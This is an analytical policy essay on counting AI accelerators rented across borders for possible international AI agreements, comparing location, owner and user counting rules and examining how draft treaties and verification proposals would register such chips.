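# Counting AI chips rented across borders: host inventories, cloud rental records and customer-state declarations

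## What a state would declare and who else records the same chips

An accelerator is a chip built to run AI workloads, such as Nvidia's H100. Governments now treat these chips as a strategic asset, and some proposals for international agreements on AI depend on knowing how many each country has. The obvious way to find out would be a declaration, which is a state's formal report of its AI computing capacity to other states or to an international body. No AI agreement requires one today. Cloud computing would complicate such declarations, because a company can use chips located in a second country and owned by a firm from a third. Two states could then count the same chip, or each could omit it, assuming the other will count it.

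The cloud company Nscale, which says it is headquartered in the UK, runs 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 accelerators at a data center in Glomfjord, Norway. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that a Singapore company, Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., had a contract for them, and that the Financial Times identified Spring as a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Spring accounted for nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales, but Nscale did not name it in the prospectus for its New York share listing. Spring is named in an exhibit to an earlier filing, a $105 million loan agreement that financed the chips. Neither document mentions ByteDance. The Financial Times reported that the arrangement is legal and that it gave ByteDance the use of Nvidia chips it could not buy in China.

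Norway is the host state, where the data center stands. Britain is the provider state, where the company renting out the capacity has its headquarters. The customer state is Singapore if one goes by the company that signed, or China if one goes by its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership. Each of the four governments could justify including the 2,304 chips in its total or leaving them out, depending on whether the rule counts chips by location, owner or user.

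### Why states might want the number

The most demanding use of a declaration would be to help verify a limit on large-scale training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that states may refuse to restrain their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. They divide verification into confirming that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. The second task requires an account of what every known data center is doing and some assurance that none is hidden. Both tasks would probably have to start from a list of data centers and chips.

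Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so Glomfjord would fall near the bottom of their range. They also caution that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools in the paper, such as devices that tap the traffic between chips. A plain inventory needs much less technology but also proves much less, because it records how many chips there are and not what they computed.

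States could also exchange totals without accepting any limit, so that neither side has to guess. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own building-by-building count came to more than 24 gigawatts. That figure covers data centers of every kind, so the share that holds accelerators is also unknown.

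Export control is a third motive, and the only one that already produces paperwork. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales to China and Macau of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. Total shipments of a product there may not exceed half of what its seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States. Applicants must also list remote users who are located in China, Russia or any of six other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Companies send these reports to one government, which is not obliged to share them with other states.

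### What counts as one chip

Regulators need a definition of "accelerator" that does not depend on what a manufacturer calls its product. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) covers graphics processors, Google-style tensor processors, custom chips and several other families, and sorts them by speed. The measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

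MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by bit length puts both on one scale. *Chip performance per dollar*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses TPP for this reason. If a chip's TPP differs across bit lengths, the highest value counts.

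A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 600 × 8, or 4,800, which is the main threshold for the strictest US category. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times as high, but a tally of "controlled chips" would count each as one chip.

The H100-equivalent (H100e) corrects for this by expressing an accelerator's rated speed as a multiple of one H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI notes that using TPP can give slightly different ratios, but the choice seldom matters because peak speed usually falls in proportion to the number of bits used for each number.

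A raw chip count can mislead, as a rental in Southeast Asia shows. According to Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, the Chinese company Tencent is reportedly renting 100,000 AI chips from the American provider Oracle for five years, and neither company has said which chips. If they are H100s, the deal amounts to 100,000 H100e. If they run as fast as a TPUv7, it amounts to 230,000. An inspector with only the raw count could not tell whether Tencent had exceeded a ceiling set between those figures.

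Even the raw count needs a rule about units. Nvidia sells some chips in racks that work as a single machine. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts one such rack, the NVL72, as 72 chips, but a customs form could plausibly list it as one item.

H100e is based on processing speeds from a specification sheet, so it does not capture differences in memory. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), the H100 and H200 have the same processing performance, and the H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory. Both score 1.0, so a treaty that used H100e alone would count them as equal, though memory matters a great deal for some AI work. American regulators addressed this problem in their 2026 rule by setting two limits, a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth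 below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

### Installed chips and chip-hours

A stock is the number of accelerators in place on a given date. A flow is the amount of use over a period, which cloud companies measure in chip-hours. One chip-hour is one accelerator rented for one hour. The 2,304 chips at Glomfjord are a stock. Running day and night for a year, they would supply about 20.2 million chip-hours.

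Chip-hours do not convert cleanly back into a number of chips. A customer billed for 20.2 million chip-hours may have held 2,304 chips all year, or ten times as many for five weeks. Dividing by the hours in a year gives the same average for both, but the second customer had more than 23,000 chips working at once. Someone worried about a large training run would care most about that peak.

Limits on training could call for measuring either a flow or a stock. A ceiling on the number of operations in a single run limits a flow, while a ceiling on capacity limits a stock. As an example of a flow, 1,000 H100s working for 30 days could perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations on 16-bit numbers, and fewer in practice, since no real workload keeps a chip at its rated peak. If a host state declares stock and a customer state declares flow, the two totals are in different units, so subtracting one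 from the other is meaningless.

Each measure also needs a more precise definition. A stock measure needs to specify when a chip starts and stops counting. Epoch AI's sales figures include chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on, and they don't subtract retired ones. A flow measure needs to specify whether it counts the hours a customer has paid for or only the hours in which the chips did any work. The reported price of the Tencent deal comes to about $1.60 per chip-hour if every chip is available around the clock for five years. Assuming an ordinary fixed-term contract, Tencent would owe that money even if the chips sat idle.

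### Forms of rental and what the provider can see

"Renting compute" covers several different transactions. In colocation, at one end of the range, a landlord supplies the building, electricity and cooling, and the tenant brings its own accelerators. The landlord bills for space and power, so it knows who the tenant is and how many megawatts the tenant draws, but it may have no list of the chips. The tenant may be a cloud company with its own customers. Nscale, for example, operates from both its own and colocated data centers.

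In a dedicated cluster, the provider installs the chips and reserves them for one customer for months or years. Glomfjord is an example, and the Oracle deal seems to be another. The provider knows the chips' model, number and exact location, and which company signed the contract. It knows much less about what that company does with the chips, particularly when the customer controls the whole machine and installs its own software.

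Customers with smaller or less regular needs rent virtual machines by the hour. A virtual machine is a slice of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer, and it can have one or more accelerators attached. The provider's systems log the account, the type of chip and the start and end times. One accelerator can serve customers from several countries in a day, so a state could sensibly claim only the hours its customers rented, not the chip itself.

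The last form of rental is paid access to a finished model. The customer sends and receives text, and the provider decides which chips to use. This is the only form of rental in which the provider handles the content of every request, but it has no particular number of chips to attribute to the customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) excludes such services from its definition of a compute provider, which covers only services that give customers flexible use of hardware. A declaration would probably have to exclude them too, since otherwise a state would have to report every fraction of a chip used to answer its citizens' questions.

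These forms overlap within single firms and on single chips. Nscale advertises whole machines, virtual machines and model-running services on the same platform. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use capacity rented from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A bank in Frankfurt that pays OpenAI for answers may therefore share an interest in one chip with OpenAI, which rents it, and the cloud company that owns it.

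Heim and colleagues find that providers who rent out hardware have at least billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the machines. From these a provider could probably work out whether a job is a large training run and how much computing it used. It could not identify the training data, or confirm that a customer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

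### Three records of the same chips

The host government would have to compile its inventory of AI chips from the records of several agencies, largely from scratch. According to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, countries treat AI computing infrastructure as strategic but don't systematically track where it is. The OECD's own method uses the public websites of nine large cloud providers, which show the types of chip available in each place but not how many there are.

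Building permits and power connections would lead officials to the sites but give only a rough idea of the chips inside. At the DayOne Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia, Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates 584,000 H100e on 473 megawatts, or about 0.8 kilowatts for each H100e, from a mixture of H100s and the much newer B300s. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a different mixture using the same power would give a different total. Customs entries could narrow the estimate, but they record arrivals, not later moves or scrapping. Where a chip needed a US export licence, the US government also has a record, because applicants must state the total processing performance (TPP) of each item, according to a clause reproduced by CustomsMobile, which republishes US trade regulations.

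Inspectors could establish the number of chips by walking the rows and reading serial numbers, but they could not learn there who uses them. A Norwegian official could count all 2,304 chips at Glomfjord without coming across the name of the user, Spring. Epoch AI has the same difficulty in Johor, where it lists both the owner and the tenant of the chips as unknown.

The provider keeps contracts and usage logs to bill correctly, and these records cover both the machines in one country and the paying customer in another. They can also span several host countries. Patrizio (2026), in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*, places Tencent's accelerators in Oracle data centers across Southeast Asia, so a single contract could correspond to entries in more than one national inventory.

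A provider's records are weakest on the identity of the customer, because its contract may be with a subsidiary or with a reseller that rents the capacity to others. Nscale may well have known that Spring belonged to ByteDance, but it could have billed Spring without knowing. Providers also have commercial reasons to keep customers' names private. Nscale's prospectus does not name the customer that accounted for 52 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Governments would need a legal power to obtain these records and an agreement on which fields to exchange.

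A customer state would ask its own companies what chips they use abroad and add up the answers. A company with a dedicated cluster can report a number of chips. One that rents virtual machines can report chip-hours from its invoices, and one that buys access to a model can report only what it spent. The government has no right to inspect a building in another country, so it depends on companies to answer honestly and on its own rules to reach the right ones. Beijing would have to make ByteDance report the contracts of its Singapore subsidiary, Spring. Singapore could ask Spring directly, and might then record the chips as used by a Singapore company.

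Suppose Beijing did ask, and reported 2,304 B200s rented in Norway, while Oslo reported 2,304 B200s at Glomfjord. The figures would match. Nscale could tell whether they referred to the same chips, but neither government could be sure unless the forms included serial numbers.

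## Counting a rented accelerator by location, by owner or by user

Adding Norway's and China's declarations would count the 2,304 Glomfjord chips twice if both countries included them, and not at all if each left them for the other to report. The same errors can occur with any accelerator that a company uses in another country, and a small table shows how large they can get.

### The table and its two sums

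Let a(i,j) be the number of chips located in state i and used by state j's companies. In a hypothetical world of three states, H is a host with a busy rental market, C is a customer whose companies rent abroad, and P is a provider with large cloud companies. H has 100,000 chips, of which its own companies use 40,000, C's companies 45,000 and P's companies 15,000. C has 200,000 chips at home, all used by its own companies. P has 500,000 at home, of which C's companies rent 20,000.

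| Chips standing in | H's companies use | C's companies use | P's companies use | Location total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 40,000 | 45,000 | 15,000 | 100,000 |
| C | 0 | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| P | 0 | 20,000 | 480,000 | 500,000 |
| User total | 40,000 | 265,000 | 495,000 | 800,000 |

Each row adds up to a state's location total, and each column adds up to its user total. Both sets of totals sum to the world stock, W, which is 800,000 here, because they group the same nine cells differently. The cells off the diagonal hold the cross-border rentals, R, which come to 45,000 + 15,000 + 20,000 = 80,000. Chips that a company uses in its own data center abroad belong in those cells too, although the company pays no rent.

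Errors begin when governments mix the two rules. Suppose each one, to be on the safe side, declares every chip that it hosts or that its companies use. State i then reports its row sum plus its column sum, minus a(i,i), because the chips it both hosts and uses would otherwise enter twice. Over all states the rows add up to W, the columns add up to W, and the subtracted cells add up to W − R. The declared total is

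W + W − (W − R) = W + R

In the example, H declares 100,000 chips, C declares 265,000 and P declares 515,000, for a total of 880,000. If each government instead declares only the chips it both hosts and uses, the total is the sum of the diagonal cells, W − R, or 40,000 + 200,000 + 480,000 = 720,000. The first total is too high and the second too low, each by 80,000, which is the size of the cross-border market.

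States could also follow different rules, each sensible in itself. Suppose H and C count by user while P counts by location. They declare 40,000, 265,000 and 500,000 chips, a total of 805,000, which looks nearly right. But the 20,000 chips in P that C's companies rent are counted twice, and the 15,000 chips in H that P's companies use are not counted at all. Someone checking the total against an independent estimate of W would see a surplus of only 5,000 and miss that 35,000 chips were counted wrongly.

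How much a double count matters depends on what the totals are for. As an estimate of the world stock, 880,000 is too high. If the totals serve as separate national ceilings, the double count might be deliberate, since each state would answer for every chip it could either shut down or use. But a rented chip would then count against two ceilings, which would discourage renting across borders. A gap seems worse for a treaty, because it leaves 80,000 chips under no ceiling, and any company could add to them by renting abroad.

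Bank statisticians have long faced the same problem with loans. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, publishes some figures that assign a loan to the lending office's country and others that assign it to the country where the bank is headquartered. According to BIS's *Residence and nationality in international financial statistics* (2024), both views have merit and the choice depends on the question. For chips, the questions include who can inspect them or switch them off, who profits from them, and who gains AI capability from them.

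### Counting by location

Counting by location is the natural choice if the purpose is to inspect chips or shut them down, because the host government can send an official to the building and, as a last resort, cut the power. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) calls territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind, and one that every state has. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) similarly argues, on technical grounds, that once every chip is in a known facility, a complete shutdown remains reliable even where finer monitoring leaves doubts.

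Other states can also check a location total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which groups checks by whether they establish a chip's location, its user or its use, rates on-site inspection as an established but invasive method. It also lists a novel method that times a chip's replies to trusted servers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a fast reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. Some of the paperwork already exists. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that Norway has required data center operators to register with the government and report basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

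The main weakness of counting by location is that the total can badly misstate who gains capability. C declares 200,000 chips, but its companies can use 265,000, about a third more. Under a ceiling of 200,000, C would comply while its companies could keep adding capacity in H without moving hardware across a border, much as Chinese companies now do by renting accelerators in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts from cloud companies, research and policy, and concluded that developers could usually send training work to American data centers without a significant loss of performance. Distance does more harm to services such as voice assistants, where users notice a delay. A location rule would therefore be easiest to evade for training, which is probably the activity that the parties to a treaty would care about most.

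H has the opposite complaint. Foreign companies use 60 percent of its chips, but all the chips count towards its total. Under a ceiling, H would have to either turn away new data centers, along with the jobs and investment that the OECD gives as a reason for wanting them, or push out foreign tenants to make room for its own companies. Providers could respond by building their next data centers in a state outside the agreement.

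Many governments would also have little or nothing to declare. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues checked the websites of six large cloud providers and found data centers in 39 countries, with graphics processors for rent in 30. They did not count private clusters or custom chips such as Google's, and the market has grown since. Still, a country with no such data center would report zero under this rule, even if its companies rented many chips abroad.

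### Counting by owner

To count by owner, suppose P's companies own the 60,000 chips in H that foreigners use, and every other chip belongs to a company of the state where it is located. H then has 40,000 chips, C has 200,000 and P has 560,000. The total is again 800,000, because every chip has one owner.

The best argument for counting by owner is that owners are comparatively easy to find. Chips are expensive, and the companies that buy them in bulk report their spending to investors. Using data from Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of frontier AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million, of which 15.7 million could be traced to a particular company. Epoch AI had placed only 15 percent in identified buildings. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the search for buildings covered only large sites.

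Ownership also gives the owner's home government a legal claim over chips abroad, because under the nationality principle of international law a state may claim jurisdiction over its own companies wherever they operate. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how far this would extend American reach, using the operators of 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies ran 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by investment value, the paper's stand-in for computing capacity. An outside estimate put 54 percent of world capacity on US soil. Adding 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent brings the share on US soil or run by American companies to about 76 percent.

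The United States has 54 percent of the world's computing capacity when counted by territory and 76 percent when counted by territory and operator combined. Richardson and colleagues call their figure an initial estimate. They could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment value, and public information on Chinese projects was scarce. They also warn that a legal claim does not guarantee control. The host state, the operator's home state and the user's state may all claim authority over one data center, and the outcome depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements.

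Owner totals are a rough measure of who profits. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and other big providers have their headquarters in the United States but build data centers worldwide. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), it is unclear how that geography affects the revenues and profits that their American subsidiaries report, partly because companies set the prices for trade between their own branches. The customer may also earn far more from a chip than its owner does.

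Owner-based counting is weakest at measuring capability. A state whose companies train leading models on rented chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, could declare almost no chips, while the provider state's count would overstate its capability. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so an owner rule would assign most of the world's capacity to the United States, regardless of who was using it.

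Ownership is also easy to transfer on paper. According to tED Magazine's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction*, a fund run by the investment firm Valor bought $5.4 billion of data center hardware, including Nvidia GB200 chips, and leased it to a subsidiary of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Nvidia also invested in the fund. Verdict, citing Bloomberg, described a similar plan for xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis, in which a special-purpose company would buy the chips and lease them to xAI for five years. These deals are meant to raise money, and everyone named here is American, but the same contract would work across borders. P's providers could sell their 60,000 chips in H to a fund registered outside the agreement, lease them back and keep serving the same customers from the same servers. P's total would then fall from 560,000 to 500,000.

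A treaty could avoid this by counting the operator instead of the legal owner. Richardson and colleagues did so, treating a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided the cloud service, and leaving out companies that supplied only money or hardware. A more extreme variant would assign chips to the country of the company that designed them. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a scheme in which the chip vendor's nationality is a third level of control, besides territory and the provider's nationality. Counting this way would give very little information, because every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues had chip data used American designs.

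### Counting by user

The user total is the relevant one for estimating how much AI a country's companies could build. For C it is 265,000 chips, and it does not change when those companies move a rental from H to P, because the move only shifts chips between two rows of the same column in the table. A location total stays the same when a tenant leaves or is replaced, and changes only when chips enter or leave the state's data centers.

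A single contract can therefore change user totals by a large amount. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, the older of the big Memphis data centers, from SpaceX, which had by then acquired xAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the site at about 280,000 H100e. If the two companies had belonged to different states, the contract would have shifted that amount from one state's user total to the other's without any chip moving. A government comparing two yearly declarations would need to know about the contract to tell a sudden build-up from a change of tenant.

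The main weakness of counting by user is that it is hard to verify. A visit to the building does not reveal the user, so the count has to rely on contracts. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates audits of the computing capacity that cloud providers supply to customers as novel and relatively invasive. These audits would also have to trace rentals past the first customer. If a C company rents from a reseller in H, the provider's books show an H customer, and the chips are counted under H instead of C.

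A customer state also has no direct way to shut the chips down. It can order its own companies to stop using them, but it has to trust that they obey. A declaration by user therefore identifies who should answer for the chips, while the practical power to stop their use stays with the host, which can cut the electricity, and the provider, which can close the account.

### Chips that do not fit one cell

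The table assumes that each chip has one user and each user belongs to one state. Both assumptions can fail in ordinary cloud business, so a declaration would need a rule for when each one fails.

Because providers bill by the chip-hour, a declaration could divide one chip among several states. If C's companies rent 3,000 chips in H for eight hours a day, they use 24,000 chip-hours a day, the same as 1,000 chips running around the clock. An entry a(i,j) can be such an average, and the totals still add up as long as someone is assigned the remaining hours.

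A treaty concerned with large training runs might ask for peak use instead, but adding peaks across countries can count the same chips twice. If C's companies rent 1,000 chips by day and P's companies rent the same 1,000 by night, each state truthfully reports a peak of 1,000, and the declarations total 2,000 chips when the host has only 1,000. Peak figures would have to go on a separate line that nobody adds across countries.

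Epoch AI counts a chip as used by a developer when the developer has it available, even if it sits idle for a time. This seems the better convention for declarations too, because a customer with 45,000 reserved chips could start a large run on all of them tomorrow. If declarations counted only active chips, the customer could also lower its total by pausing work on the reporting date.

Unrented chips are harder to count by user. Suppose 10,000 of the chips in H have no tenant on that date. The location totals still come to 800,000, but the user totals come to 790,000 because the unrented chips belong to no column. The simplest fix is to assign them to the provider's state, since the provider could use them itself, but this brings a little owner-based counting into the user total. An "unassigned" column would make the totals match without mixing the two methods, and would show how much spare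 capacity a host has.

**Multinationals and local subsidiaries.** Google is headquartered in California, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is headquartered in London. Epoch AI notes that Google divides its chips among DeepMind, other internal work and cloud customers. DeepMind's use is American if a company is assigned to the state where its ultimate parent sits, but much of it may be British if the company is assigned to the state where the people directing the work sit.

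A subsidiary in the host state causes the same difficulty. Suppose C's companies set up a firm in H to sign for the 45,000 chips they already rent there. If the signatory counts as the user, a(H,C) falls to zero and a(H,H) rises to 85,000. C's user total drops from 265,000 to 220,000, H's rises from 40,000 to 85,000, and cross-border rentals fall from 80,000 to 35,000, although neither the chips nor the engineers have moved. Under the same rule, ByteDance's Singapore company, which signed for the Glomfjord chips, would lower China's total, whatever the reason for setting it up.

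Assigning each customer to its ultimate parent's state, as US export rules based on the customer's headquarters do, closes that route. But it also applies to subsidiaries that run a real business of their own, so a carmaker's branch in H with local engineers and local customers would count as a user from C. A customer's parent can also change. BIS's *Frequently asked questions and reporting examples* recommends classifying a bank by its controlling parent, which may be the ultimate owner or a unit within a larger group, and notes that a takeover can change the bank's nationality. To settle a bank's nationality, the BIS uses the country of the supervisor responsible for the whole group, but companies that rent chips generally have no equivalent supervisor.

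**Models served to outsiders.** Instead of using their own chips, companies in H may pay a developer in C for answers from its model, which runs on chips in P. *GreenPassport* (2026) accounts for carbon emissions under this arrangement with a method that requires a record of where, and on what hardware, each request was processed. Customers have some control over where their requests are processed. *Beyond Training* lists cloud services that keep processing within chosen regions and an Anthropic setting that offers a choice between the United States and anywhere. Even if officials could divide the chips by customer state, the count would be of little use, because a customer cannot train anything on the chips that answer its requests.

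The more workable rule is to assign the chips to the company that decides what runs on them, here the developer in C. That company is not always obvious, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are also available through the cloud companies that host them. Epoch AI includes the chips behind these services in Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for the computing and books all the revenue, but excludes the equivalent chips at Microsoft from OpenAI's, because OpenAI did not pay for them. The choice may shift the estimates by 10 to 25 percent. Payment and revenue are poor guides in a treaty, though, because two companies can rewrite their revenue split without changing anything in the data center. OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote theirs in April 2026. Epoch AI also mentions a test that fits the question of capability better, which is whether the developer could reassign the chips to its own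 research.

Under any such rule, customers can lower their state's total. C's companies could give up the 20,000 chips they rent in P and buy answers from a P developer running a model on the same machines. C's user total would fall to 245,000 and P's would rise to 515,000. C's companies would lose the means to train models on those chips but keep much of the practical benefit of AI. This switch would comply with a treaty limiting training, but it would be a loophole in one meant to limit how much AI a country can put to use.

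### A declaration with two columns

A state could count by both location and user, declaring the chips it hosts and the chips its companies use abroad. No AI agreement requires such a declaration, but the table shows how it would work.

| State | Hosted | Used abroad |
|---|---|---|
| H | 100,000 | 0 |
| C | 200,000 | 65,000 |
| P | 500,000 | 15,000 |
| Sum | 800,000 | 80,000 |

The hosted column adds up to W and the used-abroad column to R. Adding the two together gives the faulty 880,000 again, so the form would have to keep them separate. Anyone who wants the world stock would read only the hosted column. Someone worried about C's capability would see that its companies use 65,000 chips abroad, in addition to the 200,000 at home.

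To calculate full user totals, the host has to report how many of its chips serve foreign companies. P hosts 500,000 chips, of which foreigners use 20,000, and its companies use 15,000 abroad, so its user total is 500,000 − 20,000 + 15,000 = 495,000. If the host names the customer states and each customer state names the hosts, the treaty body receives every cross-border figure from two governments. Suppose H reports that C's companies use 45,000 chips on its soil, but C declares only 30,000. The difference of 15,000 appears in the figures for that pair of states, whereas a single national total would hide it. Officials cannot tell from the two declarations which government is right. They would need the provider's contracts and would have to match host, provider and customer records step by step.

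BIS statistics have developed in much the same way. In BIS (2024)'s example, the London office of a German bank lends to borrowers in Brazil. One set of statistics counts the loan among German banks' claims on Brazil and omits London. Another counts it among the claims of banks in the United Kingdom on Brazil and omits Germany. A third records what German banks book in the United Kingdom and omits Brazil. Since 2013 an enhanced version has recorded the bank's location, its nationality and the borrower's country together. For chips, these correspond to the host state, the provider state and the customer state, so a treaty could also produce owner totals if each entry included the provider's nationality.

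The form still needs one definition of "its companies" that every government uses. If H classifies customers by who signed the contract and C classifies them by ultimate parent, H will list the 45,000 chips rented by a C company's subsidiary in H as domestic use, and C will list them as used abroad. Their figures for that cell won't match, even though both governments followed their instructions. Agreeing on the definition beforehand would probably prevent more disputes than inspection would.

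States outside the agreement leave gaps in the count under any layout. If a company from a non-member rents chips in H, only H declares them. If a company from C rents chips in a non-member state, only C declares them. In both cases there is no second declaration to check against. Chips that a non-member both hosts and uses appear on no form, so W becomes the members' stock plus whatever outsiders can estimate about the rest.

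## How draft AI agreements count accelerators used from abroad

People who draft AI agreements have written much about where chips are located and what they compute, but very little about the nationality of the companies that rent them. Under one draft with full treaty text, the 2,304 accelerators at Glomfjord would most naturally appear in Norway's declaration, but this is an inference because the text has no rule for chips that a foreign company uses.

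*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want governments to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks until someone can do it safely. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would collect the declarations. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not yet exist.

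### Clusters, borders and "jurisdiction"

Parties to the draft would declare clusters, not single chips. A "covered chip cluster" is a group of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H200s would exceed the threshold because they have more memory, even though they count as only 16 H100-equivalents (H100e). Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if their machines are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work jointly on a job. A data center with tenants from five countries is therefore one cluster. Ten H100s in Norway linked to ten in Sweden for a shared job also seem to be one cluster, and no clause assigns it to either state.

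Under Article V, each party must ensure that all covered clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in facilities it has declared to the agency. It must submit a register of "their" clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues define twenty terms in the draft, but not "jurisdiction".

Most of the surrounding text suggests a territorial test, which counts clusters by where they are located. An appendix has each country search for clusters within its own borders, and one clause suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. The strongest evidence is the wording on surprise inspections. As a precedent, the draft quotes the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspections "in the territory or in any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of a member, but the draft's own article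 leaves out "control" and requires the nation where the site stands to admit the inspectors. Under a territorial test, Norway is the only state with anything to declare in the Glomfjord case, whereas a control test might have brought in China if Beijing could direct what ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary does.

The register would list each cluster's location, the type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them, but not the owner or user. Parties must give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Renting chips out doesn't move them, so a change of tenant would presumably need no notice. If an American company rented a whole data center to a Chinese tenant, its entry in the register would not change.

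### What happens if two parties read it differently

Article I complicates the territorial reading because it allows only parties to "own or operate AI chips" that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A British official could reasonably conclude that Britain's clusters include those that Nscale operates abroad, and could list Glomfjord as well. The agency would then have the same 2,304 chips on two registers, though it could find the error fairly easily by matching serial numbers.

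The opposite error, in which neither state registers the chips, is harder to spot. Suppose a British company runs a cluster in Norway, but Norway lists only clusters that Norwegian companies run and Britain lists only those on British soil. The agency would then have no serial numbers to compare. Norway would still have to declare the building, because the draft ties the duty to declare facilities to jurisdiction, and inspectors would find the unregistered chips there. In this case, that duty makes up for the vaguer duty to register "their" clusters.

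The same difficulty arises with training runs. Each party must report in advance any run above 10²² operations by "any entity within its jurisdiction". Norway, Britain, Singapore and China could each claim jurisdiction over the Glomfjord site or a company involved there, so all four might report the run, or each might leave it to the others. There would be little time to sort this out. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, or about 2,800 chip-hours. Even if a B200 were no faster than an H100, the Glomfjord chips would reach that total in a little over an hour and pass 10²⁴, above which runs are banned, in about five days. The main safeguard is the inspector in the building, who must approve the run whichever state was supposed to report it.

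A party that suspects a violation can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. If that fails, it can go to the Executive Council, which may order extra monitoring, require a state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. The council would at first consist of the United States and China and would act only by consensus. A dispute over whether China should have reported a ByteDance run could therefore end in deadlock, because China could block any decision.

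Scher and colleagues do consider users in other countries when they discuss banned research. In their example, a company in one jurisdiction hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. They would make every state involved responsible for its part, whether that is funding, supervising or hosting the work. This overlap is harmless for a ban, since three states can all forbid the same act, but in a chip count a cluster reported by all three would be counted three times.

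### Owners, custodians and records of use

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests a registry in which "AI chip owners / data center operators" record the chips they own and where those chips are. A sale would require an update with the new owner and location. Scher and Thiergart rate the idea as highly feasible and think governments could set it up in less than a year.

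This registry would record the owner, which the draft treaty leaves out, but still not the user. Only a sale triggers an update, so a sale and leaseback would change the entry even though the user stayed the same, while renting the chips to a new foreign tenant would not. Because the text joins owners and operators with a slash, a landlord and tenant in a colocation facility might each expect the other to register the chips.

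Scher and Thiergart describe a second set of records, kept by data center operators, on how chips are used. The simpler version lists each job's project, model and size, and whether it is training or inference (running a finished model). The detailed version holds everything an inspector would need to repeat a training run. Neither version records the customer's nationality. They write that know-your-customer rules, under which a provider checks who its customers are, are a step towards such records but are unlikely to apply in international verification. They do not explain why, but the reason may be that they assume a government that spends billions on cheating, and a provider under that government's authority would be a poor source of evidence against it. This objection seems weaker when the provider answers to a different state from the customer, as Nscale does.

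*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes a third approach, in which the custodians of chips would report how much computing they do to both agencies in their home countries and a new international office. Later, the hardware would send its figures directly to that office. If Nscale is the custodian at Glomfjord and its home is Britain, the national report would go to Britain, whereas Norway would supply the register under Scher and colleagues' proposal. The international office would avoid part of the problem because it would receive each custodian's figures once and would not need to add up national totals. It would still have to assign each chip to a state if it wanted to compare countries.

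### Compute accounting and duplicated operations

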